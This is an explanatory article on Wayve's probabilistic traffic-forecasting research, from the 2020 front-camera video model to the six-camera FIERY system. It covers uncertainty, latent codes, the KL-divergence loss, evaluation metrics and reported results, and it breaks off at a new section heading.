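# Alex Kendall and Wayve's probabilistic prediction of traffic, from the 2020 video model to FIERY

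## Why Kendall linked safe driving to predicting other road users

Alex Kendall is a computer-vision researcher and the chief executive of Wayve, a London self-driving software company he co-founded in 2017 after a PhD at the University of Cambridge. Most of the industry then relied on hand-written rules, maps and several kinds of sensor. Kendall proposed that a single neural network could learn to drive from raw data, according to the University of Cambridge's *Wayve autonomous car*. In September 2026, Wayve (2026) announced supervised autonomous rides in London on Uber's platform. Mercedes-Benz signed a deal the same month to put Wayve's software in cars within two years, according to Lambert's *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* (2026).

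Kendall is also an author of two papers, both led by Anthony Hu of Wayve and Cambridge, on training neural networks to forecast several possible futures of a traffic scene. The 2020 model uses one front camera, and FIERY, from 2021, uses six cameras around the car. The reasoning behind them dates back to 2017 and appears mostly in papers Kendall co-wrote. His own slides, thesis and talks overlap with those papers but differ slightly in emphasis.

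### What a driving network produces

Researchers call the car that carries the cameras the *ego-vehicle*. A network can compute several descriptions of the scene from the cameras' images. *Semantic segmentation* gives every pixel a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, and *instance segmentation* also separates one car from another. *Depth* is the distance from the camera to whatever each pixel shows. *Optical flow* is how far and in which direction each point in the image moves between one frame and the next. Some networks also convert the images into a *bird's-eye view*, a map of the ground around the ego-vehicle from directly above, and classify the map's cells instead of pixels.

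The usual score for segmentation is *intersection-over-union* (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. Suppose a car covers 100 map cells and the network marks 100 cells as car, 80 of them correctly. The combined area is 120 cells, so the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67, even though the network found 80% of the car's cells.

All of this describes a scene the cameras have already recorded, whereas a forecasting network has to produce the same kinds of output for future moments.

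### Errors that travel downstream

*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) contains the fullest version of the safety argument. Its seven authors, all Cambridge researchers, include Kendall and his PhD supervisor, Roberto Cipolla. They describe driving software as a pipeline in which a perception stage turns sensor readings into a description of the scene, a prediction stage anticipates how other road users will move, and a decision stage turns those forecasts into steering and speed. Prediction matters for safety because the car cannot tell from road users' current positions alone whether the vehicle ahead may brake or a pedestrian may step off the kerb. The paper puts the practical horizon for prediction at about 3.3 seconds, because a laser scanner has a range of roughly 100 metres and a car at the speed limit covers about 30 metres a second.

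In a pipeline, each stage treats the previous stage's output as fact, so the whole system can fail even when every component meets its own error target. The paper's real-world example is the first death involving an assisted driving system, in May 2016, when the perception software mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky and the motion planner acted on that mistake.

Their remedy is for each stage to pass on its uncertainty along with its answer, and for the next stage to take that uncertainty as an input. In their hypothetical example, an oncoming red car at a junction is about to turn left across the path of the blue ego-vehicle. The perception stage detects the red car but misses both its flashing indicator and its position in the turning lane. In a conventional system, the prediction stage receives "no indicator" as a fact and has no basis for predicting a turn. In the proposed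 system, the perception stage may make the same mistake, but it outputs probabilities, so the decision stage can respond to the chance that the car will turn.

As a hypothetical example, suppose perception gives a probability of 0.2 that a car's indicator is flashing, and that cars turn 90% of the time when it is and 5% of the time when it is not. The probability of a turn is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22. If perception had reported only "no indicator", the forecast would have been 0.05. A planner might well slow down at 0.22 but not at 0.05.

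The junction example is a thought experiment, though, and it works only if the perception network is uncertain when it is likely to be wrong. If the network is confident but wrong about the indicator, it gives the later stages no useful information. McAllister and colleagues concede that existing approximations can understate a model's uncertainty. They also say they know of no research on feeding perceptual uncertainty into scene prediction, so in 2017 this middle step was a proposal.

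Kendall's own slides for *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* open with the question "How can we make autonomous vehicles safe?" and divide the three stages into seven modules, from object detection to control. The next slide reads "This doesn't scale…". The slides then turn to end-to-end learning, which trains one network from sensor input to driving output instead of joining separately built modules. Kendall concludes that safe autonomous vehicles need Bayesian deep learning, meaning neural networks that output probabilities reflecting what they do not know. Motion prediction is one of many items on the slides. The explicit statement that anticipating other people's movements keeps a car out of danger comes from text he wrote with co-authors.

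His other solo work from the period has the same focus. In his thesis, *Geometry and Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2017), Kendall wrote that "our models should be aware of what they do not know" and linked measuring uncertainty to safety. In slides for a talk, Kendall (2019) described the performance of conventional systems as "saturating" however many engineers worked on them. The slide cites California's disengagement reports, which count the times a test car handed control to its human driver or the driver took over. This evidence is loose because the slide marks human performance in crashes per 1,000 miles, and a disengagement is not necessarily a crash.

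### Two kinds of uncertainty

In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) set out to measure two kinds of model uncertainty separately. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the situation, such as a distant object, a reflective surface or an overexposed image, and more training data does not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, so more training data reduces it.

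For aleatoric uncertainty, Kendall and Gal had the network output a variance $\sigma^2$ next to each answer. In the basic form of their method, the training penalty for a pixel with error $e$ is

$$\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2$$

A large variance shrinks the first term, which reduces the weight of errors on hard pixels, but it also increases the second term. The total loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error. The network therefore learns where it tends to be wrong without anyone labelling the difficult places.

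To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they ran the same image through the network 50 times, switching off a random part of the network each time. Where the predictions differ between passes, the training data was not enough to determine the answer. The total variance is roughly the variance of the predictions across passes plus the average variance the network predicts.

They tested the distinction by shrinking the training set and by showing the networks unfamiliar images. On Make3D, a depth dataset, epistemic variance fell from 7.73 with a quarter of the training data to 2.78 with all of it, while aleatoric variance barely changed (0.506 to 0.485). When the network trained on the full dataset was shown indoor scenes from another dataset, epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and aleatoric variance stayed low, at 0.461. In segmentation, moving from street scenes to indoor ones raised the epistemic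 measure almost ninefold, but it also more than doubled the aleatoric measure, from 0.111 to 0.264. That increase is hard to reconcile with their summary that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase in unfamiliar situations.

Kendall and Gal concluded that safety-critical systems need epistemic uncertainty, because it is the kind that identifies situations the model has never encountered. But it was slow to compute. One pass took 150 milliseconds on their hardware, and 50 passes often made the network 50 times slower, or about seven and a half seconds per image. That is too slow for driving, and they left a real-time method to future work. They also wrote that high uncertainty could likely have averted the 2016 crash, and Kendall's post *Deep Learning Is Not Good Enough, We Need Bayesian Deep Learning* makes a similar point about the same accident. The claim is plausible, but their experiments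 covered segmentation and depth on standard datasets and did not reconstruct the crash.

They also did not forecast anyone's movements, and their vocabulary needs some care when applied to traffic. Kendall and Gal's conference poster describes aleatoric uncertainty as something that better sensors can explain away. Better sensors can clear up a blurred indicator light, but they can't settle whether a driver who is still undecided will turn, and forecasting mostly involves this second kind of uncertainty. The definitions are also still disputed, as the title of a recent paper shows: *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026).

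### Why an average forecast is dangerous

A single forecast can mislead a planner when several outcomes are possible. In a hypothetical example, a car is about to overtake a cyclist, who has a 0.7 probability of riding straight on and a 0.3 probability of swerving 1.5 metres towards the car, perhaps to avoid a pothole. The mean forecast is a sideways movement of 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 metres. A planner that leaves a gap of 1 metre would therefore calculate that 0.55 metres will remain, but in 30% of cases the cyclist would move 0.5 metres further than the gap allows.

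The 0.45-metre movement never happens, but ordinary training pushes a network towards forecasting it. If the penalty is the squared error, forecasting this mean gives the lowest expected penalty, 0.47, compared with 0.68 for always forecasting "straight on" and 1.58 for always forecasting the swerve.

Adding a variance, as Kendall and Gal did, helps only partly. A bell curve with the right mean and the right spread (a standard deviation of 0.69 metres) gives a 21% chance that the cyclist moves more than a metre, when the true figure is 30%. It also assigns most of the probability to positions between the two outcomes, where the cyclist will not be. The planner needs a forecast that represents the two outcomes separately.

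A future with several distinct likely outcomes is *multimodal*. To produce one, the models that Hu and Kendall worked on take an extra input, a *latent code*, which is a short list of numbers drawn at random that selects which possible future the network will generate. One draw might give the straight path and another the swerve. The difficulty is learning which codes to draw, and how often, from the past alone. For that the models need a measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another, and they use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

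$$D_{KL}(F \,\|\, P) = \sum_x F(x)\,\log\frac{F(x)}{P(x)}$$

Let $F$ be the cyclist's true probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3. If $P$ is identical, the divergence is zero. If $P$ is 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.08 (with natural logarithms). If $P$ gives the swerve only 0.05 instead of 0.3, the divergence is 0.32, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. In this direction, the divergence is largest when a forecast rules out something that does happen. In the 2020 model, $P$ is the present distribution, computed from images up to now, and $F$ is the future distribution, which during training is also computed from what happened next.

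### The case against independent, map-based forecasts

Conventional systems did forecast other road users. In *Probabilistic Future Prediction for Video Scene Understanding*, Hu, Cotter, Kendall and colleagues (2020) object that these systems model each road user individually, with hand-crafted behaviours, and so largely assume that road users act independently of each other.

When two drivers approach a narrow gap between parked cars from opposite ends, they watch each other, and almost always one enters while the other waits. If each driver goes first half the time, multiplying separate forecasts for the two gives a 25% chance that both enter and a 25% chance that both wait. The combined forecast therefore puts half its probability on outcomes that hardly ever occur, even though each driver's forecast is correct on its own.

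The objection applies more to conventional driving systems than to the research of the time. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work that made probabilistic forecasts of road users' paths, with several possible outcomes. They say their model differs in that it predicts the whole video scene instead of individual paths, and is used to control a car.

The other complaint, made with FIERY in 2021, was about maps. Conventional systems extrapolate each road user's current motion and use a high-definition map, a detailed survey of lanes and how they connect, to generate the paths that a vehicle might take. This works while people follow the lanes, but it helps little in predicting a cyclist who swerves round a pothole or a van that stops in the carriageway, and it fails where roadworks have made the map out of date. However, a map holds information that cameras may miss, such as a turn-only lane whose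 markings are hidden under a queue of cars, and a system without a map has to infer this from the scene. Wayve also had a commercial stake in whether maps were needed. *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke, E and colleagues, 2021), a position paper by Kendall and three others at Wayve, called for a rethink of an industry "rooted in decisions made a decade ago".

Both objections concern other people's behaviour, which McAllister and colleagues had already pointed out depends on the ego-vehicle. In a pipeline that predicts first and decides afterwards, the forecast is the same whatever the car goes on to do. But when two lanes merge, the driver alongside pulls in if the ego-vehicle slows and drops back if it does not. Forecasts that ignore this dependence quickly become very uncertain. Over 3 to 10 seconds, they warn, the possible positions of other vehicles could cover the entire road,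 and a planner that took all of that uncertainty into account would find no clear path. Passing uncertainty down the pipeline is therefore not enough, and they recommend predicting the scene jointly with the car's own decisions. Researchers now use the term *world model* for a learned model of how a scene will evolve, often one that takes the ego-vehicle's actions as an input.

The same dependence complicates testing. In *open-loop* testing, researchers compare a model's outputs with a recording, in which the other drivers responded to whoever was driving at the time. In *closed-loop* testing, the model drives, on a road or in a simulator, and its actions change what happens next. Researchers can use an open-loop test to check whether a model gave the cyclist's swerve a probability near 0.3, but they need a closed-loop test to see whether the car then left more room. McAllister and colleagues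 wanted developers to judge each component by how it affected the finished vehicle's crashes, comfort and journey efficiency, not by its score in isolation.

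## The 2020 video model and how it learns several futures from one recording

A car waiting at a junction might turn left, turn right or go straight on, but a recording shows only one of these. This makes it hard to train a network that produces a single forecast. If it forecasts a left turn and the recorded car went straight on, it incurs a large penalty, even if the left turn was just as likely. *A Probabilistic U-Net for Segmentation of Ambiguous Images* (2018) described a similar method, which learned from images that each had several alternative labellings. Hu and colleagues had only one outcome per scene, so their model had to learn the alternatives from other recordings of similar scenes.

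In their model, the *present distribution* over latent codes represents what could happen after the images so far, and the *future distribution* represents what happened in that recording. During training, the network forecasts with a code from the future distribution, which gives it a hint about the outcome. At the same time, the present distribution learns to match the future distribution, because a car on the road has no future frames.

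### From camera frames to forecasts

The model takes one second of video from the front camera (five frames) and forecasts the next two seconds (ten frames). Two perception networks process each frame. One had already learned segmentation and depth from four public street-scene datasets, and the other is a ready-made optical-flow network called PWC-Net. Wayve's *Learned urban driving* (2019) gives the reason for these three tasks: segmentation identifies what is around the car, depth gives the geometry, and flow captures how things are moving. Hu and Kendall's team did not forecast raw pixels because much of the detail in an image is irrelevant to driving.

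Hu and colleagues also ran the perception networks on the later frames and used the outputs as training labels. This saved a great deal of hand labelling, but any systematic mistake the networks made became part of the training target. In one example in their supplement, the model's forecast outlines a bus more cleanly than the label does.

Next, a temporal module combines the features of the five frames. It has four blocks, and each applies several filters in parallel: one for patterns within a frame, one for horizontal motion, one for vertical motion and one for both together. Each block also averages the features over large areas of the image to add context. Each motion filter spans two neighbouring frames, so four blocks in a row cover all five. The module outputs a grid of numbers, the *scene representation*, which summarises the past second.

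A small network computes the present distribution from this representation. According to the supplement by Hu and colleagues, the latent code has 16 numbers, so the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number, which define a bell curve (a Gaussian). A similar network computes the future distribution from the current scene representation and the representations one and two seconds later.

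A recurrent network, which feeds its own output back in at each step, then generates the future. It starts from the scene representation and uses the latent code to produce features for one frame after another. Three decoders turn each frame's features into segmentation, depth and flow. After training, the model draws the code from the present distribution, and drawing another code gives another future.

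### One code for the whole scene

The model copies the same 16-number code to every position in the image features and reuses it at all ten time steps. If it drew a new code for each frame, a car could start turning left in one frame and go straight in the next. If it drew a separate code for each car, two drivers facing each other at a narrow gap could both enter it, which is the flaw of forecasting each car independently. With a shared code, the network can learn that when one driver enters, the other waits. In *Compositional Video Prediction*, Ye, Singh and colleagues also used one random variable for a whole predicted sequence.

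The drawback is that the model has to represent everything undecided in the scene with 16 numbers. A cyclist setting off and a van further back pulling out may be unrelated events, and ten such yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible combinations. FIERY kept the single code. In *StretchBEV*, Akan and Güney (2022) argued that a single distribution limits the variety of longer forecasts, and they used a new distribution at each time step instead. *Stochastic Future Prediction in Real World Driving Scenarios* (2022) compared three samples from a reproduced version of FIERY and found them almost identical. Neither work tested the 2020 model directly, but it has the same restriction.

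### How the loss makes the model cover every outcome

The term that links the two distributions is the KL divergence, with the future distribution $F$ first and the present distribution $P$ second:

$$L_{\text{probabilistic}} = D_{KL}(F \,\|\, P)$$

As in the cyclist example, this order penalises $P$ most for ruling out something that does happen, a behaviour that *An Introduction to Variational Inference* (2021) calls "zero avoiding". If some recordings of a junction show left turns and others show cars going straight on, each recording moves $P$ towards the outcome it shows, and $P$ has to assign probability to both.

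No two recordings have the same past, so the method works only if the temporal module gives similar situations similar representations, even when details such as the weather or the colour of a car differ. The supplement to *FIERY* (2021) shows examples of similar situations grouped in this way.

To see what the loss does, suppose the latent code is a single number, and that after the same past a car turns left half the time and goes straight half the time. Write $N(m, v)$ for a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The future distribution is $N(-2, 0.25)$ for recordings of a left turn and $N(2, 0.25)$ for recordings of a car going straight. The present distribution has to be the same Gaussian in both cases, because the past is the same.

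The best single Gaussian takes the mean and variance of the two outcomes pooled, a general result that *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) sets out. Here the mean is 0 and the variance is $0.25 + 2^2 = 4.25$. Whichever outcome the recording shows, the divergence is

$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{4.25}{0.25} + \frac{0.25 + 2^2}{2 \times 4.25} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\ln 17 \approx 1.42 \text{ nats,}$$

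where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If $P$ copied the left-turn distribution instead, the divergence would be 0 for left turns and 32 for the rest, an average of 16. Training therefore strongly favours covering both outcomes.

If the two distributions were in the opposite order, training could favour a $P$ that dropped an outcome. Measured that way against the pooled outcomes, a $P$ that copied only the left turn would score 0.69, while the wide Gaussian would score about 2.1.

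With the wide Gaussian, the decoders would often have to work from codes that were rare in training when the model runs. About 37% of the codes drawn from $N(0, 4.25)$ fall within 1 of zero, but only about 2% of the codes used in training did. Researchers call this the *hole problem*, and *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) describes it in a family of image-generating networks that also draw latent codes. *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization* (2022) reports that codes from such holes can produce obscure or corrupted images.

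The network can reduce the problem by rearranging its latent space, because both distributions and the decoders train together. If it moved the outcomes to $N(-0.8, 0.36)$ and $N(0.8, 0.36)$, the best $P$ would be $N(0, 1)$. The divergence would fall to 0.51 and the gap around zero would largely close, but the two sets of codes would overlap, with about 9% of each set on the wrong side of zero.

Hu (2022) points out in the doctoral thesis *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* that one bell curve can still produce distinct futures because the decoder is non-linear. A small change in the code near zero can switch the forecast from one manoeuvre to the other.

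It is hard to tell how well the real model closed its holes. The KL term had a weight of 0.005 in the total loss, while the forecasting and control losses each had a weight of 1. Hu explains that reducing this weight helps prevent a failure in which the two distributions match exactly but the codes carry no information. But a small weight also reduces the pressure to rearrange the codes. In the thesis, some codes gave futures that "did not seem to correspond to anything interpretable", notably when the code was far from the mean or the scene was complex. In the illustration the hole is at the mean, so these failures may come more from rare codes at the edges than from gaps between outcomes.

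*Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that diffusion models, which turn random noise into data in many small steps, avoid the mismatch by construction. According to Hu's website, Wayve's more recent world model GAIA-2 uses flow matching, a related technique.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Hu and colleagues trained the model's temporal, forecasting and control parts on 30 hours of driving that several drivers recorded over six months in a busy European city. They weighted the data so that driving straight ahead did not dominate, and tested the model on routes that did not overlap with the training routes.

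The baseline repeats the current frame's segmentation, depth and flow as its forecast. The main score is the average percentage improvement over this baseline, two seconds ahead. The model scored 13.6% without its probabilistic part and 20.0% with it. With the probabilistic part, depth error was 34% lower than the baseline's and flow error was 15% lower. Segmentation IoU was only 11% higher, rising from 0.356 to 0.396, and an IoU of about 0.4 is still low.

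The probabilistic part also improved three existing temporal modules that Hu and colleagues tried in place of their own, though by less: from 6.9% to 8.1%, from 7.4% to 9.0% and from 9.6% to 13.8%. Improvement across several modules is better evidence for the method than the 20.0% figure alone.

On Cityscapes, a public dataset, the model reached an IoU of 0.416 about 0.6 seconds ahead, compared with 0.408 for the best earlier method listed in the paper. According to Hu's thesis, these scores use the mean forecast. They therefore show that training with latent codes can improve a single forecast, but they don't measure whether the model produces a good range of futures.

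The training loss may also have made the longer forecasts worse. It gives each successive frame 0.6 times the weight of the one before, so the first three frames get 79% of the total. The frame two seconds ahead, when a left turn and a straight path have had time to diverge, gets 1% of the first frame's weight.

### Whether the sampled futures are the right ones

The most direct evidence that the model predicts several futures is a set of pictures. At one junction, four latent codes gave four forecasts: the ego-vehicle stays still, goes straight on, turns left or turns right. On a busy street, one code gave a future in which traffic stops and another gave a future in which it keeps moving. Hu and colleagues picked out these manoeuvres by eye.

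In the junction example, the futures differ in what the ego-vehicle does. The model forecasts the view from a moving camera, so it must also forecast the camera's movement. But a planner chooses the ego-vehicle's route and needs the range of ways other people might respond. The forecasting network takes no planned action as an input, so it cannot compare what happens if the car slows with what happens if it does not. McAllister and colleagues had recommended forecasting the scene jointly with the car's decisions, which this model does only in part.

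To measure accuracy and variety together, Hu and colleagues defined a *diversity distance metric*, where lower is better:

$$\text{DDM} = \min_S d(Y, S) - \mathbb{E}\,[d(S, S')]$$

Here $Y$ is the recorded future, $S$ and $S'$ are sampled futures, and $d$ is the error between two futures (for segmentation, 1 minus the IoU). The first term is the error of the best sample, and the second is the average difference between samples. Their temporal module scored 0.424 on segmentation, against 0.469 for the next best, but the flow scores were nearly equal, at 2.676 and 2.683. All the models compared used the same probabilistic method, so the results rank temporal modules and do not test the method against an alternative.

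The metric also rewards variety whether or not it is justified. Suppose cars at a junction go straight on 90% of the time and turn left 10% of the time, and that $d$ is 0 for matching futures and 1 otherwise. With enough samples, any model that produces both futures will include the recorded one, so the first term is zero. A model with the correct 90:10 split scores −0.18. A model that samples the two equally scores −0.5, which counts as better, even though it predicts left turns five times too often.

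The Probabilistic U-Net work used the *generalized energy distance*, which compares the samples with several true outcomes for the same input:

$$D^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}[d(S, Y)] - \mathbb{E}[d(S, S')] - \mathbb{E}[d(Y, Y')]$$

In the junction example, the correct model scores 0 and the 50:50 model scores 0.32. Nobody can calculate this score for a single recorded scene, because the recording has no second outcome $Y'$. But only the last term needs $Y'$, and that term is the same for every model, so averaging the other two terms over many recordings would still favour the correct probabilities. Replacing the average error with the smallest error removed this check, so the published results don't show whether a future that appears in 30% of samples happens 30% of the time.

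### What the entropy measures

Hu and colleagues also wrote that their framework can "automatically infer which scenes are unusual or unexpected" from the entropy of the present distribution. For 16 independent Gaussians with standard deviations $\sigma_i$, the entropy is

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{16} \frac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e\,\sigma_i^2),$$

so it depends only on how widely the codes spread. They expect low entropy on a one-way street, where every code gives much the same future, and high entropy at junctions and roundabouts.

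A network may have trained on thousands of junctions and still be right to forecast several outcomes at the next one, which is aleatoric uncertainty. A flooded street is unfamiliar, so it calls for epistemic uncertainty even if only one thing can happen there. The 2020 model's loss does not make the standard deviations grow when the images are unlike the training data, so the model could produce a narrow distribution for a scene it has no basis to forecast. It has no equivalent of the repeated passes that Kendall and Gal used to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

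The entropy is also an imperfect count of possible futures. In the one-dimensional illustration, it falls from 2.14 to 1.42 nats when the network rearranges its codes, although the same two outcomes remain equally likely. Hu and colleagues support the claim only with illustrated scenes, including an intersection and a street with traffic. They did not run a proper test, which would check whether entropy can separate familiar scenes with several outcomes from unfamiliar scenes with one.

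### What prediction added to driving

The last part of the model is a driving policy, which outputs speed and steering and learns by copying human drivers. Hu and colleagues compared its average errors under four kinds of training:

| Policy | Steering error | Speed error |
|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 0.049 | 0.048 |
| Video, no prediction training | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| Video, deterministic prediction | 0.036 | 0.030 |
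| Video, probabilistic prediction | 0.033 | 0.026 |

The best policy's steering error is 33% lower than the single-frame policy's, and its speed error is 46% lower. Most of the improvement comes from using video and training the network to predict the future. Switching from deterministic to probabilistic prediction accounts for a little under a fifth of the reduction in each error. Hu and colleagues wrote that all the probabilistic models beat their deterministic counterparts, but with one of the existing temporal modules the steering error rose from 0.039 to 0.040. They report one figure per model, with no spread over repeated training runs, so differences this small may be noise.

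The policy also never receives a sampled future. It takes the scene representation as input and outputs a command, and Hu states in the thesis that the latent code is not an input. Some information about likely outcomes may reach the policy indirectly, because the present distribution comes from the same representation. But the policy cannot sample ten futures and leave more room because the cyclist swerves in three of them. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that learning to forecast gives the network a better description of the present scene for copying a driver. Hu and colleagues left it to future work to feed the forecasts into the policy.

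In an October 2020 talk abstract, *Predicting the future for autonomous driving*, Hu (2020) presented the world model as a way to anticipate the future "for safer driving". But the control test was open-loop, so the policy's mistakes could not build up. Wayve had written the year before that open-loop metrics were considered poor indicators of how a system drives.

Low error on recordings doesn't guarantee good driving, as an earlier Wayve experiment showed. In *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning* (2019), which Kendall co-wrote, Hawke, Shen and colleagues found that a policy given the car's current speed learned to repeat it. This is often nearly right on a recording, since speed changes little from one moment to the next, but on the road the car could not pull away from a standstill. The car's speed can also be inferred from video, so some of the improvement in speed error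 could come from the same shortcut. Detecting this would require closed-loop driving, which Hu left to later work.

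## How FIERY forecasts vehicles from six cameras

The 2020 model forecasts what the front camera will see, so its forecasts mix other people's movements with the ego-vehicle's own. FIERY, which Hu, Kendall and six colleagues at Wayve and Cambridge published in 2021, instead forecasts a map of which patches of ground other vehicles will occupy over the next two seconds, and which vehicle will be in each.

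The input is 18 images, taken by six cameras at three moments half a second apart. Together, the cameras cover the full view around the car. According to the *FIERY* project page, the design uses cameras because they are cheaper than laser scanners and have higher resolution, and it trains a single network to avoid the errors that build up when separate modules feed one another.

### From images to a map of the ground

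A camera pixel gives the direction of an object but not its distance, so a piece of an image could belong to several places on the map. FIERY spreads the piece over those places according to how likely each one is.

An encoder first reduces each image to 28 rows of 60 features, each a list of 64 numbers describing one patch of the image. For each feature, it also outputs probabilities for 48 depths, a metre apart, between 2 and 50 metres. The model places a copy of the feature at every depth along the line of sight and multiplies each copy by the probability of that depth. If the probability is 0.7 at 20 metres and 0.2 at 21 metres, those two positions receive 70% and 20% of the feature, and the remaining 10% is spread over the other 46. Six cameras give 6 × 28 × 60 × 48 = 483,840 points per time step.

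The model uses each camera's known position and angle on the car to place every point in three dimensions. It then adds up the points above each half-metre square of ground, producing a grid of 200 by 200 cells that covers 100 m by 100 m. FIERY takes this procedure from an earlier model, Lift-Splat. The training loss does not score the depths directly, but the network still learns them because a wrong depth puts a car in the wrong cell, which raises the loss.

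The ego-vehicle also moves between frames, travelling 5 metres at a speed of 10 metres a second, so a parked car would appear to jump ten cells. FIERY uses the ego-vehicle's recorded motion to shift and rotate the past grids so that they line up with the present one. A parked car then stays in the same cell, and anything that still changes position is moving. A temporal module like the one in the 2020 model combines the three grids into one scene representation.

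### From a latent code to tracked vehicles

As in the 2020 model, the network computes a present distribution from the scene representation, and one random latent code drawn from it determines the future of the whole scene. The code has 32 numbers, up from 16 in the 2020 model.

The future distribution, which is used only in training, has changed more. The 2020 model computed it from features of later video frames. FIERY computes it from the labels for those frames. The labels give the true positions, outlines and movements of the vehicles, which are exactly what the model has to forecast. They are all in the present frame of reference, which removes the ego-vehicle's future movement from the forecast, so two sampled futures can differ in what other drivers do.

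FIERY has no driving policy and, like the 2020 model, doesn't take a planned action as an input. The team left both to future work.

A recurrent network predicts the future in half-second steps. The loss gives each step 0.95 times the weight of the one before, so the step two seconds ahead has 86% of the weight of the first, compared with 1% in the 2020 model.

At each step the decoder outputs four maps:

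- the segmentation, which marks the cells that contain a vehicle;
- the probability that each cell is the centre of a vehicle;
- an offset from each vehicle cell to the centre of its vehicle;
- the flow, which is how far each vehicle moves by the next step.

The system takes the peaks of the centre map as vehicle centres and assigns each vehicle cell to the centre closest to where its offset points. This separates two cars parked bumper to bumper, which segmentation alone would merge. The system then moves each centre along the flow and matches it to a centre in the next step, using a standard algorithm for finding the best overall set of pairs. Each vehicle therefore keeps one identity throughout the forecast.

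### How the team scored the forecasts

*Video Panoptic Quality* (VPQ) measures outlines and identities together. A predicted vehicle counts as a match if its IoU with a real vehicle is above 0.5 and its identity is consistent over time. For one frame, the score is

$$\frac{\text{sum of the IoUs of the matches}}{\text{matches} + \frac{1}{2}\,\text{false detections} + \frac{1}{2}\,\text{misses}}$$

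Suppose a model matches two cars with IoUs of 0.8 and 0.6, predicts one car that does not exist and misses one real car. The score is 1.4/3, or 0.47. If the second car's predicted identity had changed since the previous frame, that match would count as another false detection and another miss, and the score would fall to 0.8/3, or 0.27. Published scores cover all the forecast frames and are percentages.

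The main tests used nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long and labelled twice a second. The table gives VPQ for forecasts up to two seconds ahead, in a 30-metre square around the ego-vehicle (near) and in the full 100-metre square (far). The first two rows are simple baselines, and the next six are versions of FIERY, each with one part removed.

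| Version | VPQ near | VPQ far |
|---|---|---|
| Every vehicle stays where it is | 43.1 | 24.5 |
| Every vehicle continues its past motion | 43.8 | 24.9 |
| FIERY with no past frames | 40.3 | 24.1 |
| FIERY without aligning past grids | 41.7 | 24.6 |
| FIERY forecasting all steps at once | 44.2 | 26.2 |
| FIERY without flow | 44.6 | 26.9 |
| FIERY with all depths equally likely | 46.8 | 27.8 |
| FIERY without latent codes (deterministic) | 48.3 | 28.5 |
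| FIERY | 50.2 | 29.9 |

Assuming that nothing moves scores almost as well as extrapolating motion, which suggests that much of VPQ depends on detecting vehicles, many of them stationary. Among FIERY's parts, those that handle geometry and tracking matter most. Aligning the past grids adds 8.5 points of VPQ near the car, while the latent codes add 1.9, the least of the six parts tested. At far range, the latent codes add 1.4 points of VPQ but only 0.1 points of IoU.

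When Akan and Güney reproduced FIERY, they got a VPQ of 50.5 at near range, 0.3 points above the published score, and 29.0 at far range, 0.9 points below it. Both VPQ gains are larger than these differences, though only slightly at far range.

For the headline scores in the table, the team set the latent code to the mean of the present distribution instead of sampling it randomly, which gives one forecast per scene. The improvement over the deterministic version must therefore come from training. *FIERY* attributes it to the hint from the future distribution, which a deterministic model does not get.

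On a second dataset, from Lyft, FIERY scored 50.0 near and 29.2 far, compared with 37.5 and 21.2 for extrapolation. It also beat an earlier forecasting network, Fishing Net, with a segmentation IoU of 57.6 two seconds ahead, compared with 44.3 for Fishing Net using laser scans and 30.0 using cameras. The team took this as a hint that cameras are becoming competitive with laser scanners, but the two systems use different networks as well as different sensors.

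### Whether the sampled futures differ

To test the random samples, the team used the generalised energy distance, with 1 − VPQ as the distance $d$ between two futures. With only one recorded future per scene, the term that compares true futures drops out, which leaves

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[d(S, Y)] - \mathbb{E}[d(S, S')]$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are sampled futures, $Y$ is the recorded one, and lower is better.

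This fixes the main flaw in the 2020 diversity metric. At the junction where cars go straight on 90% of the time and turn left 10% of the time, a model with the right probabilities now scores 0.18 on average, and one that samples the two outcomes equally often scores 0.50. But a model that never predicts the left turn scores 0.20, so the new metric barely penalises leaving out a rare outcome, which may be the one that matters for safety.

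With ten samples per scene, and scores multiplied by 100, FIERY got 90.5 near and 105.1 far. The team compared it with three other ways of producing several futures:

- A network with several output heads, trained mostly through whichever head is closest to the truth, scored 96.6 and 122.3.
- Dropout, the method Kendall and Gal had used for epistemic uncertainty, scored 92.5 and 116.5.
- A model that draws its codes from the same fixed bell curve in every scene scored 93.2 and 109.6.

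FIERY was best at both ranges, though only by 2 points near the car.

Akan and Güney's reproduction contradicts these results. Using the official implementation, they measured 106.09 near and 140.36 far, and they wrote that FIERY's samples "converge to the mean". A rough calculation supports them. If all the samples were identical, the second term would be zero and the score would be twice 100 − VPQ. Their far VPQ of 29.0 would then give a score of 142, close to what they measured. (The near score would be 99, so this score and VPQ evidently average over scenes slightly differently.) By the same calculation, the published far score of 105.1 requires samples that differ a great deal. Akan and Güney were presenting a competing model, but they had no obvious reason to get FIERY's VPQ right and its diversity wrong. It is unclear which result is correct, so FIERY's diversity is less well established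 than its accuracy.

### How one recording per scene can teach several futures

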